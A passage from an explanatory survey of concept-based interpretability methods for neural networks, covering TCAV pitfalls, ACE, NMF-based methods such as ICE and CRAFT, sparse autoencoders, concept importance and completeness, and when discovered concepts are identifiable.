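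Using more random pictures is therefore a good way to stabilise the direction, but it only partly stabilises the score. Averaging the scores of many fits, as Kim and colleagues do, helps. Looking at the sensitivities themselves also helps, because when most of them are close to zero for a class, there is no clear answer to report for that class.

### Concepts that occur together

In the experiment with coloured shapes, "red" had a misleadingly high score for "striped triangles" in a network trained on data where only triangles could be red. Nicolson and colleagues also trained two other networks. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When red and triangles always occurred together, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The comparison suggests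 that the association between red and triangles in the training data caused the high score.

Nicolson and colleagues call such overlap between CAVs entanglement and attribute it to the network, but the examples probably contributed too. Their pictures of "red" showed four red objects, with shapes that occurred in the dataset. If only triangles could be red, every picture of "red" also showed triangles, and no classifier could have told the colour from the shape. Pictures of red squares and circles would have distinguished entanglement in the network from overlap caused by the examples, although the network had not been trained on such objects.

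Concepts that exclude each other are entangled in the opposite way. An object in these pictures could have only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours pointed partly away from each other. The direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green", so "red" could score highly for a class because blue made the network less likely to predict that class.

The recommended check is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of CAVs and compare it with what one would expect. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the CAV for "sidewalk" was similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity to "hedge" makes sense because many of the example hedges stood beside a path or road. A user who sees this can collect pictures of hedges in other places. But the check only reveals overlap with concepts the user has thought to include.

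### Confounding and the causal effect of a concept

Statisticians would call the red triangles a case of confounding, where two things occur together and one gets credit for the other's effect. Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the example of a user who wants to know how the concept "male" affects a classifier's score for "doctor".

Suppose this classifier responds only to white coats, giving a score of 0.9 to pictures with a coat and 0.1 to pictures without one. If 80 per cent of the men in a collection wear coats and 30 per cent of the women do, the average score is 0.74 for men and 0.34 for women. The gap of 0.40 comes entirely from the coats, although it looks like a large effect of gender. Changing each man into a woman and leaving the coat as it was would not change any score.

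The causal concept effect is the result of this second comparison:

effect = average score with the concept present − average score with it absent, everything else being equal

Here it is 0. The condition "everything else being equal" is what separates it from the simple difference between groups.

TCAV also estimates the effect of a change, but the change is a step along a direction in the activations. If the direction for "male" came from pictures in which men usually wore coats, a step along it may add some "coat" as well. TCAV can then attribute to "male" an effect that is partly due to "coat", even if it measures the effect of the direction correctly. The causal concept effect avoids this by changing the picture instead of the activations.

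A printed timestamp is easy to add or remove, but there is usually no simple way to do the same with a concept such as "male" in a photograph. Pahde and colleagues obtained their true directions by adding and removing timestamps. Goyal and colleagues use generative models, which are networks that produce pictures, to make versions of each picture with and without the concept. They report that this captures at least part of the true effect. The result may still be confounded, because a generative model also learns from pictures. If coats and men go together in its training data, it may remove the coat along with the man.

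### Layers and positions

A user of TCAV also has to choose a layer, and Nicolson and colleagues found that this choice can reverse the answer. In a network trained on coloured shapes, "cross" raised the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next, although classifiers could identify shapes from either layer with over 93 per cent accuracy. In a network trained on ImageNet, results from the layers near the end conflicted on whether stripes mattered to "tiger" and "leopard".

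To measure how common this is, they check at each layer whether the TCAV score is above or below its neutral value, which is the average score of CAVs fitted to random pictures:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above neutral − 0.5)|

Consistency is 1 if all eight of the layers tested agree, 0.5 if six are on one side and two on the other, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for the coloured shapes and 0.868 for a selection of 6 classes and 16 concepts from ImageNet. An average of 0.868 means that about 93 per cent of the layers were on the majority side. Both averages are far above the roughly 0.27 expected if each layer fell on either side at random. Still, consistency was 0.5 or lower for 23 per cent of the combinations of class and concept in the coloured shapes, and for 14 per cent in ImageNet.

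Perfect agreement is also unlikely for a mathematical reason. Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding a CAV at one layer can have the same effect, for every input, as adding a CAV at a later layer only if the computation between the two layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. Most image classifiers contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 0.5 to an activation of 2 before this step raises the output by 0.5, but adding 0.5 to an activation of −1 leaves the output at zero, so no single vector added at the later layer can reproduce both effects.

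CAVs for "striped" at different layers matched each other better than random directions did. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that these CAVs represent different components of the same concept. When they generated pictures to match the CAV for "car", early layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable parts of cars. Disagreement between layers may therefore be informative rather than a mistake, but a result from a single layer can't reveal it. The researchers recommend fitting CAVs at several layers.

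A concept's position in the example pictures can also matter, because a CAV has separate weights for each position on the layer's grid of activations. Nicolson and colleagues map the length of the weight vector at each position. If the stripes are on the left in most of the striped examples, the map is bright on the left, and the CAV represents "stripes on the left". When the concept's position varied freely, single CAVs still had uneven maps, but the unevenness cancelled out over 30 fits with different random pictures.

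To avoid an unwanted pattern, one can vary the concept's position, for example by flipping the examples at random. Examples with a fixed position can also be used to test whether a network is sensitive to location. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ from neutral, which shows that the network was sensitive to where the stripes were.

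### Changing the negative examples in a medical case

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They based the setting on an earlier study that had used CAVs for the same purpose. They tested 12 medical concepts that experts had labelled, including regular and irregular streaks, and three things that might mislead the network: a ruler, dark corners and dark borders.

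With random pictures as the negative examples, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, which is close to guessing. So Nicolson and colleagues instead used pictures in which the experts had marked the concept as absent. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but the meaning of the directions changed. The direction for "regular vascular structures" became most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", with a cosine similarity of 0.11, and its similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. This pattern did not appear with random negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues think it arose because both directions pointed away from the same negative pictures.

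The similarity is small and arguably reasonable, because skin with regular vessels and skin with irregular vessels both have visible vessels, which the "absent" pictures lack. But a direction that mainly represents "visible vessels" cannot show whether the network responds to their regularity. The natural way to test that is to compare regular with irregular vessels, which is relative TCAV.

The TCAV scores showed little sign of a problem. Many were consistent across layers with either set of negative examples, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of CAVs can give meaningful scores for the medical concepts. Their caution seems right, because a plausible result from a classifier that is barely more accurate than guessing is not good evidence that the network reasons like a doctor.

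The rulers, corners and borders were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent. The position map for "dark borders" was bright mainly at the top, so the researchers flipped the pictures at random and fitted the CAVs again. The new classifiers were more accurate and gave significant scores at more layers, though the map hardly changed. Even then, the evidence was weak for dark corners and contradictory for rulers, which seemed to count toward melanoma at one layer and against it at another. The classifiers at those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either answer.

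### Which concepts to supply, and how many

Users also choose which concepts to test, and Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that many popular choices are too hard for a network to learn. They reason that if "bed" explains "bedroom", beds should be at least as easy for the network to recognise as bedrooms. They compared concepts and classes using normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain something above pictures that don't, adjusted for how rare it is. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts in Broden and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species.

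The problem also affects the concepts that explanations use. One existing method explained the class "bathroom", which scored 43.3 per cent, using the concepts toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). For all ten classes that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the class itself.

The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while only a linear classifier on top of another network's features was trained to recognise the concepts. Repeating the comparison with features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on the concepts either.

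A network can rely on concepts that are harder to detect than the class, so the argument that rules them out is also too strong. Suppose a network has three independent detectors for objects found in bathrooms, each right 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote among them is right 78 per cent of the time, so the class is easier to detect than any of the three concepts.

Some evidence from language models suggests that training can involve a concept before a probe can detect it well. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties of words, such as part of speech, through the training of two models. They measured how strongly the training error responded to changes along each property's directions, compared with a control task that used random labels. This sensitivity first peaked before the probe's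 steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. However, the directions came from probes, and the results may not carry over to images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is still sensible, for the more modest reason that when a classifier can barely recognise a concept, the resulting CAV has no clear meaning, whether or not the network uses the concept.

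The researchers also studied how many concepts people can handle, using 125 online workers who mostly knew little about machine learning. The workers looked at a picture, marked which concepts on a list they could see, and guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. Software combined their marks into a score for each class, and if a worker marked every concept correctly, the network's choice would get the highest score. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each class and no concepts.

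| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

When the workers could choose the length of an explanation, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, while some existing methods use hundreds. The limit is based on what people preferred and how well they recognised the concepts, since their guesses were about equally good with 8 and with 32. It applies to explanations that add up many concepts, and a TCAV test of "striped" and "dotted" is well below it. However, the concept explanations had only a small advantage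 over example pictures, which is a reason for caution about how much any list of concepts helps people predict what a network will do.

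## How are concepts extracted from activations without labels?

Methods that discover concepts either group similar image segments, as ACE does, or express each activation vector as a sum of shared directions, as matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders do.

### Grouping pieces of pictures

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on 100 ImageNet classes, with Inception V3 as the classifier and 50 training pictures for each class. ACE first cuts each picture into segments, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, because large segments can contain whole objects while smaller ones contain parts or textures. It then enlarges each segment to the size of a normal picture, fills any remaining space with grey and runs it through the network to record its activations at one layer.

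Next, K-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 groups. It starts with 25 points in activation space, assigns every segment to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its segments, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each group is a candidate concept. To remove outliers, ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each group. It also drops groups that have very few segments or whose segments come from only one or a few pictures. Finally, it ranks the remaining groups by their TCAV scores.

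Fifty pictures yield about 7,250 segments, but the method keeps at most 1,000 of them (25 groups of 40). A pattern that occurs in only a few pictures of the class will not become a concept, even if the network relies on it in those pictures.

ACE lacks the labels that help define concepts in TCAV, so its concepts depend partly on the segmentation and the choice of layer. Segmentation limits the concepts to patches of a picture, so ACE is unlikely to find a property of the whole scene, such as how crowded it is. The layer determines which segments count as similar. Ghorbani and colleagues examined several layers and chose a fairly late one as a compromise between matching textures and matching objects.

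The number of groups affects how finely ACE separates concepts. In one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues do not know whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them. They chose K-means because it gave the best results of the clustering algorithms they tried, so their judgement of what makes a good concept influenced the method.

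### Testing ACE's concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images, with 15 questions on ACE's concepts and 15 on hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Participants were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with Broden's, a difference of about a third of a question per person. Both scores are too close to perfect to show which concepts are more coherent.

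In another test, participants saw four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and they picked the ACE set as more meaningful 96 per cent of the time. They then described their choice in one word, and on average about 56 per cent of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Participants agreed less about what the segments had in common than about which segments belonged together.

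These tests cannot show whether the network uses a concept. To find out, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new pictures, assigned each segment to its nearest concept, and added or removed concepts in order of importance. With only the top five concepts, the network reached about 80 per cent of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the pictures it had previously got right. Some of these errors may have occurred because pictures with large pieces missing are unlike the training pictures. They also removed concepts in random order for comparison, but this controls for the missing pieces only if the randomly chosen concepts cover as much of the picture.

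They then scattered segments from each class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. Guessing would give about 0.1 per cent. For many classes, then, the network's classification depends much more on which pieces are present than on how they are arranged.

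The collages help interpret ACE's best-known result, that players' jerseys matter more than the ball for the class "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them, so the network had many chances to learn this association. Jerseys scattered over a blank image also seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball". This is stronger evidence than the TCAV ranking alone, because it shows how the network responds to jerseys without a court, a ball or a game.

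### Activations as weighted sums

K-means treats each segment as an example of exactly one concept, although a picture of a wheel on a road contains two. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that ACE's clustering and several more flexible methods are versions of one problem:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of A contains the activations for one picture or piece of a picture. Each row of D, the dictionary, is a direction that may represent a concept. Each row of Z contains the weights for combining these directions to rebuild the corresponding row of A. Finding Z and D is called dictionary learning, and the usual aim is to minimize the sum of the squared differences between A and ZD.

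If the only aim is to rebuild the activations, many dictionaries are equally good. For example, if three pictures have the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), two different dictionaries can rebuild them exactly.

| Picture | Activations | Weights on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Weights on (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Q | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| R | (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

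All six weights are non-zero with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only four are non-zero with (2, 1) and (1, 2). A method designed to produce sparsity, meaning few non-zero weights, will therefore select (2, 1) and (1, 2). In the resulting description, P contains one pattern, Q contains the other and R contains both.

This simpler description may be wrong. If the network's first activation responds only to stripes and its second only to grass, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the correct directions and all three pictures contain both concepts. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption when each input contains only a few of the possible concepts, but we cannot confirm it from the activations alone.

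Each method adds its own restriction to the basic problem.

| Method | Restriction | Result for P, Q and R with two directions |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of Z has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | (1.5, 1.5) for P and Q, (3, 3) for R |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are at right angles | Directions along (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Z and D contain no negative numbers | Many exact answers, including both dictionaries above |

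K-means does badly here because it cannot represent R as a combination of P and Q. Its two centres also point in the same direction, so they differ only in strength. PCA can rebuild all three pictures, but its direction along (1, −1) gives P a positive weight and Q a negative one, so a single "concept" has two meanings. PCA also looks for directions in which the data vary, so, as Fel and colleagues point out, it may miss a dog's head if every picture in the class shows one.

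NMF can only add directions together, so it tends to find parts that make up a whole. It suits layers whose activations are never negative, which are common in image classifiers. But it does not determine which of the two dictionaries in the example to choose.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 pictures for each. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, PCA rebuilt the activations with a relative error of 0.54, and none of its weights were zero. NMF had an error of 0.57 with 44 per cent of its weights at zero, and K-means had an error of 0.66 with 95 per cent at zero. The researchers favour NMF as a compromise because it rebuilds the activations almost as well as PCA while using fewer directions for each picture.

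### Factorising a class with ICE and CRAFT

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE (invertible concept-based explanation), which applies NMF to a late layer of an image classifier. A has one row for each position on the layer's grid, so software can highlight the parts of a picture where a direction has a large weight.

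The main advantage over ACE is that a user can reverse the process. Multiplying Z by D gives approximate activations, and running the rest of the network on them shows how much the prediction changes. ACE doesn't allow this check because it discards most segments. Zhang and colleagues tested between 5 and 50 concepts per class in two ResNet50 classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for bird species. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close and K-means was worst. With at least 30 concepts, using the approximate activations from PCA or NMF lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 per cent.

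Zhang and colleagues then tested whether 157 online participants could understand the concepts. Each question showed a picture with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example pictures. Participants had to match the region to the right concept, and a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Network and pictures | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
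| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA preserved the predictions best but was the hardest to understand, so directions can be faithful to a model without making sense to people. NMF was clearly easier to understand than PCA in all three cases, but its advantage over K-means was statistically significant only for Inception V3. All the participants' scores are somewhat too high, because Zhang and colleagues excluded people who did worse than guessing. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding, since participants in the ResNet50 test on ImageNet reported about 78 per cent confidence with both NMF and PCA but were right about twice as often with NMF.

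CRAFT also uses NMF. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, worried that ACE's grey filling might distort the activations, so they replaced segments with rectangular crops, since many networks are already trained on cropped pictures. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions, which gives one row of A per crop. It selects the pictures that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not, so that the explanation covers the network's mistakes. When a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in ImageNet's pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to clear snow.

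ICE puts all image positions into one matrix and describes them with the same directions. It therefore seems doubtful that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts, which is Fel and colleagues' criticism of it.

CRAFT's more useful addition is a way to divide a concept that people find confusing. It takes the 10 per cent of crops with the largest weights for that concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may still separate things that it later merges. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out, from five crops, the one that came from a different concept in the same class. Machine learning experts succeeded 70 per cent of the time with the original concepts and 75 per cent with the sub-concepts. Other participants succeeded 61 and 67 per cent of the time, and only their improvement was statistically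 significant. ACE's score of 99 per cent does not show that its concepts are clearer, because its test used different images and a different number of choices.

Fel and colleagues also measured whether explanations help people predict a network's answers to new pictures. They divided participants' accuracy by the accuracy of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

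| Task | CRAFT | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| Types of leaf | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Two species of fox | 0.87 | 0.78 |

CRAFT helped people a lot in finding the bias and slightly with the leaves. For the foxes, where the aim was to understand complicated mistakes, people did better without either method. Concepts that make sense may not explain the cases a user is most likely to ask about.

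### Sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT usually find a few dozen directions for one class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands that are not tied to any class. It has two parts. The encoder calculates the weights from an activation vector a, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder's weights W, the constants b and c, and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and the matching d is that latent's direction.

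For the three pictures above, the encoder could calculate z₁ = (2a₁ − a₂) / 3 and z₂ = (2a₂ − a₁) / 3, with (2, 1) and (1, 2) as the decoder's directions. Picture P then gives z = (1, 0), Q gives (0, 1) and R gives (1, 1), as in the table. The encoder detects the first pattern with weights along (2, −1), although the pattern is (2, 1), because the minus sign cancels the contribution of the other pattern. Pahde and colleagues found the same difference between a classifier's weights and the change a concept causes in the activations.

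A common way to train an SAE is to minimise

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leads to fewer active latents and usually a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes the active latents too small. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 must reconstruct a vector of length 5, and λ is 1, the loss is (5 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 4.5, below the correct value of 5.

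An SAE could also reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its weights smaller, without becoming sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or including that length in the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 study of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, used such penalties in its comparison models.

The TopK design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) needs no sparsity penalty because it keeps only the k strongest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. The paper compared designs with 128 active latents by running GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations. For the same reconstruction error, TopK disturbed the model's predictions less than the alternatives. The paper reports less confidence in these runs than in those on GPT-2, but the results were consistent.

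A fixed k can be too rigid, because some inputs contain more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. With an average of 32 active latents, this gave a lower rebuilding error than TopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. On GPT-2 it also did better than JumpReLU, a design that gives each latent its own threshold, but on Gemma the results were mixed.

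The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, which is normally larger than the number of activations in each vector. *DB-KSVD* (2025) fitted 4,096 directions to image representations of 384 or 768 numbers each. This many directions can be combined in countless ways to rebuild the same vector, and the sparsity rule determines which is used. A small dictionary may force several patterns to share a direction, while a large one may contain dead latents, which almost never respond to anything. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and found that an additional training term removed almost all dead latents.

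In 2025 and 2026, researchers used SAEs for more than describing models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites recent work that uses them to steer a language model's reasoning, make it refuse requests, train search systems and select training data. Some of these uses don't require a latent to match a human concept. For example, a latent can help filter data even if nobody can describe precisely what it responds to.

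In vision, much of the work is on DINOv2, an image model trained without class labels. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) extracted more than 32,000 recurring patterns from it and published them for people to browse. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found 16,000 directions, including one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals and one that responded to barbers but not to their customers. These striking examples do not show how interpretable the thousands of other directions are.

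Researchers have not settled how to judge SAEs. *DB-KSVD* noted that vision had no standard benchmark comparable to SAEBench, a collection of tests for language models. As Kůr and colleagues point out, SAEBench also showed that an SAE that scores better on measures such as rebuilding error is not necessarily more useful in practice. In 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* investigated how interpretable vision SAEs are, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared SAEs with concepts that people have labelled, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined the benchmarks themselves.

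### Measuring the importance of a discovered concept

Finding concepts and measuring their importance to the prediction are separate steps, because a direction can help reconstruct the activations without affecting the prediction. For example, grass may account for much of the activity in pictures of St Bernard dogs but have no effect on the score for "St Bernard".

ACE uses the TCAV score for the second step. CRAFT instead varies the concepts' weights and observes how the output changes. It multiplies each weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network, many times over. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index:

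importance = average variance of the output when only this concept varies / total variance of the output

Suppose a picture contains two concepts, "stripes" and "grass", each with a weight of 1, and the class score is three times the stripes weight plus the grass weight. Varying the weights gives stripes a Sobol index of 0.9 and grass an index of 0.1. If every picture behaves this way, both concepts have a TCAV score of 1, even though stripes affects the class score more. Unlike TCAV, the Sobol index does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score.

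A deletion test can check such a ranking. It sets the most important concept's weight to zero, then the next one's, and records the class score each time. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly. An insertion test starts with all the weights at zero and adds concepts back, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. When Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on more than 100,000 images, the score changed faster in both tests when concepts were ranked by Sobol index than when they were ranked by TCAV score. This supports ranking by the Sobol index, but the index and both tests rely on changing the weights of the same concepts, so they share any error in the dictionary.

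The ranking becomes simple when the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, as it is just before the final step of many classifiers. Each concept then contributes separately to the score, and the best order for deletion is from the largest contribution to the smallest. Fel and colleagues proved in 2023 that four existing importance measures all give the best possible order in this case. One of them is occlusion, which measures how far the score falls when a concept is removed. At earlier layers, concepts can interact, and different measures may give different orders.

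### Testing whether the concepts are complete

A list of important concepts may still leave out much of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They first calculate how strongly each concept is present in each part of an input. A small additional network then learns to turn these values back into activations, and the rest of the original network makes a prediction from them. The score compares the accuracy of this prediction with that of the original network:

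completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If a network is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, and predictions using only the concepts are right 80 per cent of the time, completeness is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues use a network whose answer depends on a combination of concepts to show why high TCAV scores are not enough. In a simple version, the network answers "yes" if a picture contains either stripes or dots, but not both. If dots are present half the time, knowing only whether there are stripes doesn't help predict the answer, so the completeness of "stripes" alone is 0. The completeness of the two concepts together is 1. TCAV can miss both concepts, because adding stripes raises the "yes" score when there are no dots and lowers it when there are.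 The TCAV score for stripes can therefore be a neutral 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit between concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. They add the concepts one at a time in every possible order and average how much each one increases completeness. In the example, stripes and dots each add 0 if they come first and 1 if they come second, so each gets a share of 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues also search for a set of concepts with a high completeness score, while encouraging each concept to match a consistent set of image patches and to differ from the others. They tested their method on artificial images with 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People looked at patches typical of each discovered concept and identified the shape the patches had in common. They found all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' method, compared with an average of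 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for K-means and 3.0 for a version of ACE. The test somewhat favours Yeh and colleagues' method, which searches for concepts that predict the labels, because it counts only those concepts as correct.

In a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two mainly matched negative phrases and two mainly matched positive ones. Yeh and colleagues then added phrases typical of one concept at a time to the end of the reviews. The average score, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 with no added phrases, 0.103 with phrases from the concept that matched direct criticism, and 0.678 with phrases from the one that matched strong praise. This confirms that the network responds to the phrases, but it is weaker evidence about the directions, because phrases such as "wasting my time" would probably lower the score whatever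 concept they came from.

Completeness in this sense depends on correct labels. If the concepts and the original network are equally accurate but make mistakes on different pictures, completeness is still 1. Kůr and colleagues instead compare outputs with the network's own outputs, and prove a relation between three kinds of error:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × rebuilding error

The rebuilding error is the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the difference between the outputs the network computes from each. It is at most L times the rebuilding error, where L is the most that the remaining layers can magnify a difference in activations. The completeness error is the smallest output error that any calculation from the concept weights could achieve, so it is no larger than the fidelity error. A dictionary that rebuilds the activations perfectly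 is therefore complete, whatever method produced it.

Kůr and colleagues checked the relation on a ResNet-50 with PCA, NMF, K-means and two kinds of autoencoder. Just before the final layer, most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the class scores. The fidelity error there was therefore only about a quarter of the limit, so a moderately poor reconstruction can still preserve predictions well.

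Kůr and colleagues stress that their guarantees do not cover what the concepts mean. For example, suppose a class score is twice the first activation minus the second, so picture R scores 3. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), one concept contributes 6 and the other −3. With (2, 1) and (1, 2), one contributes 3 and the other 0. Both dictionaries are complete, and each predicts exactly how deleting one of its concepts changes the score. But a user of the first dictionary would report that two concepts pull the score in opposite directions, while a user of the second would report that a single concept explains all of it.

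## Do discovered concepts come back on a second run?

The answer depends heavily on the method. PCA returns the same directions given the same activations, but two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed may share fewer than half of their latents.

### Why several answers fit equally well

A factorisation rebuilds the activations as ZD, where Z contains the weights and D the directions. Let R be any invertible matrix, which is a square matrix whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Then

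ZD = (ZR)(R⁻¹D)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. ZR is a new set of weights and R⁻¹D a new dictionary, and together they rebuild the activations exactly as well as the old pair. The two dictionaries that both fitted the three example pictures are related in this way, with (2, 1) and (1, 2) as the rows of R⁻¹.

Some choices of R are harmless because they only reorder or rescale the concepts. Most mix them, turning "stripes" and "grass" into, say, "stripes with some grass" and "grass with some stripes". Only the added constraints can distinguish between these versions. Non-negativity excludes any R that would produce a negative number, and sparsity excludes any R that would make more weights non-zero. If several answers satisfy the constraints, the algorithm's starting point may determine which one it reaches.

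### When the original concepts can be recovered

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when the constraints are strong enough. They assume that a few properties, such as an object's colour and size, generate each picture, and that each activation vector is a weighted sum of one direction per property. A method identifies the properties if it is guaranteed to recover the amount of each one in every picture, apart from their order and scale. They argue that there is little reason to trust a method with unknown properties if it cannot do this even for known ones.

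PCA identifies the properties if their directions are at right angles, their amounts are uncorrelated, and the variances of those amounts are unequal. To see why the variances must differ, suppose two uncorrelated properties have variances of 4 and 1. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees replaces the two amounts with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The covariance of the new amounts is (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5. PCA requires uncorrelated amounts, so it rules out this rotation. If both variances were 1, the covariance would be 0 and PCA could not distinguish the mixed properties from the real ones. Leemann and colleagues think concepts in real networks are unlikely to be at right angles.

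Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for weights that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others, and its directions don't have to be at right angles. Independence is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose that two independent properties are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have variance 1. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, but whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference is 0. ICA can therefore reject this mixture, although PCA cannot. The proof for ICA requires that at most one property follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), because two independent Gaussian properties with equal variances stay independent after any rotation.

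Real properties are often correlated. Most of ImageNet's pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background, and Leemann and colleagues found a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. They therefore proposed disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), which assumes that a small change in one property, such as the colour of a bird's wings, affects different pixels from a small change in another, such as the colour of its head. DMA looks for directions that respond to separate sets of pixels. The proof makes no assumption about how the properties are distributed, but it requires the network to ignore any change in a picture that none of the properties could cause.

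To compare the methods, Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes that varied in six known properties. They examined a layer with six activations and scored each method from 0 to 1 by how closely its directions matched the properties one to one.

| Method | No correlation | Strong correlation | Very strong correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single activations | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.238 |
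| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.409 |
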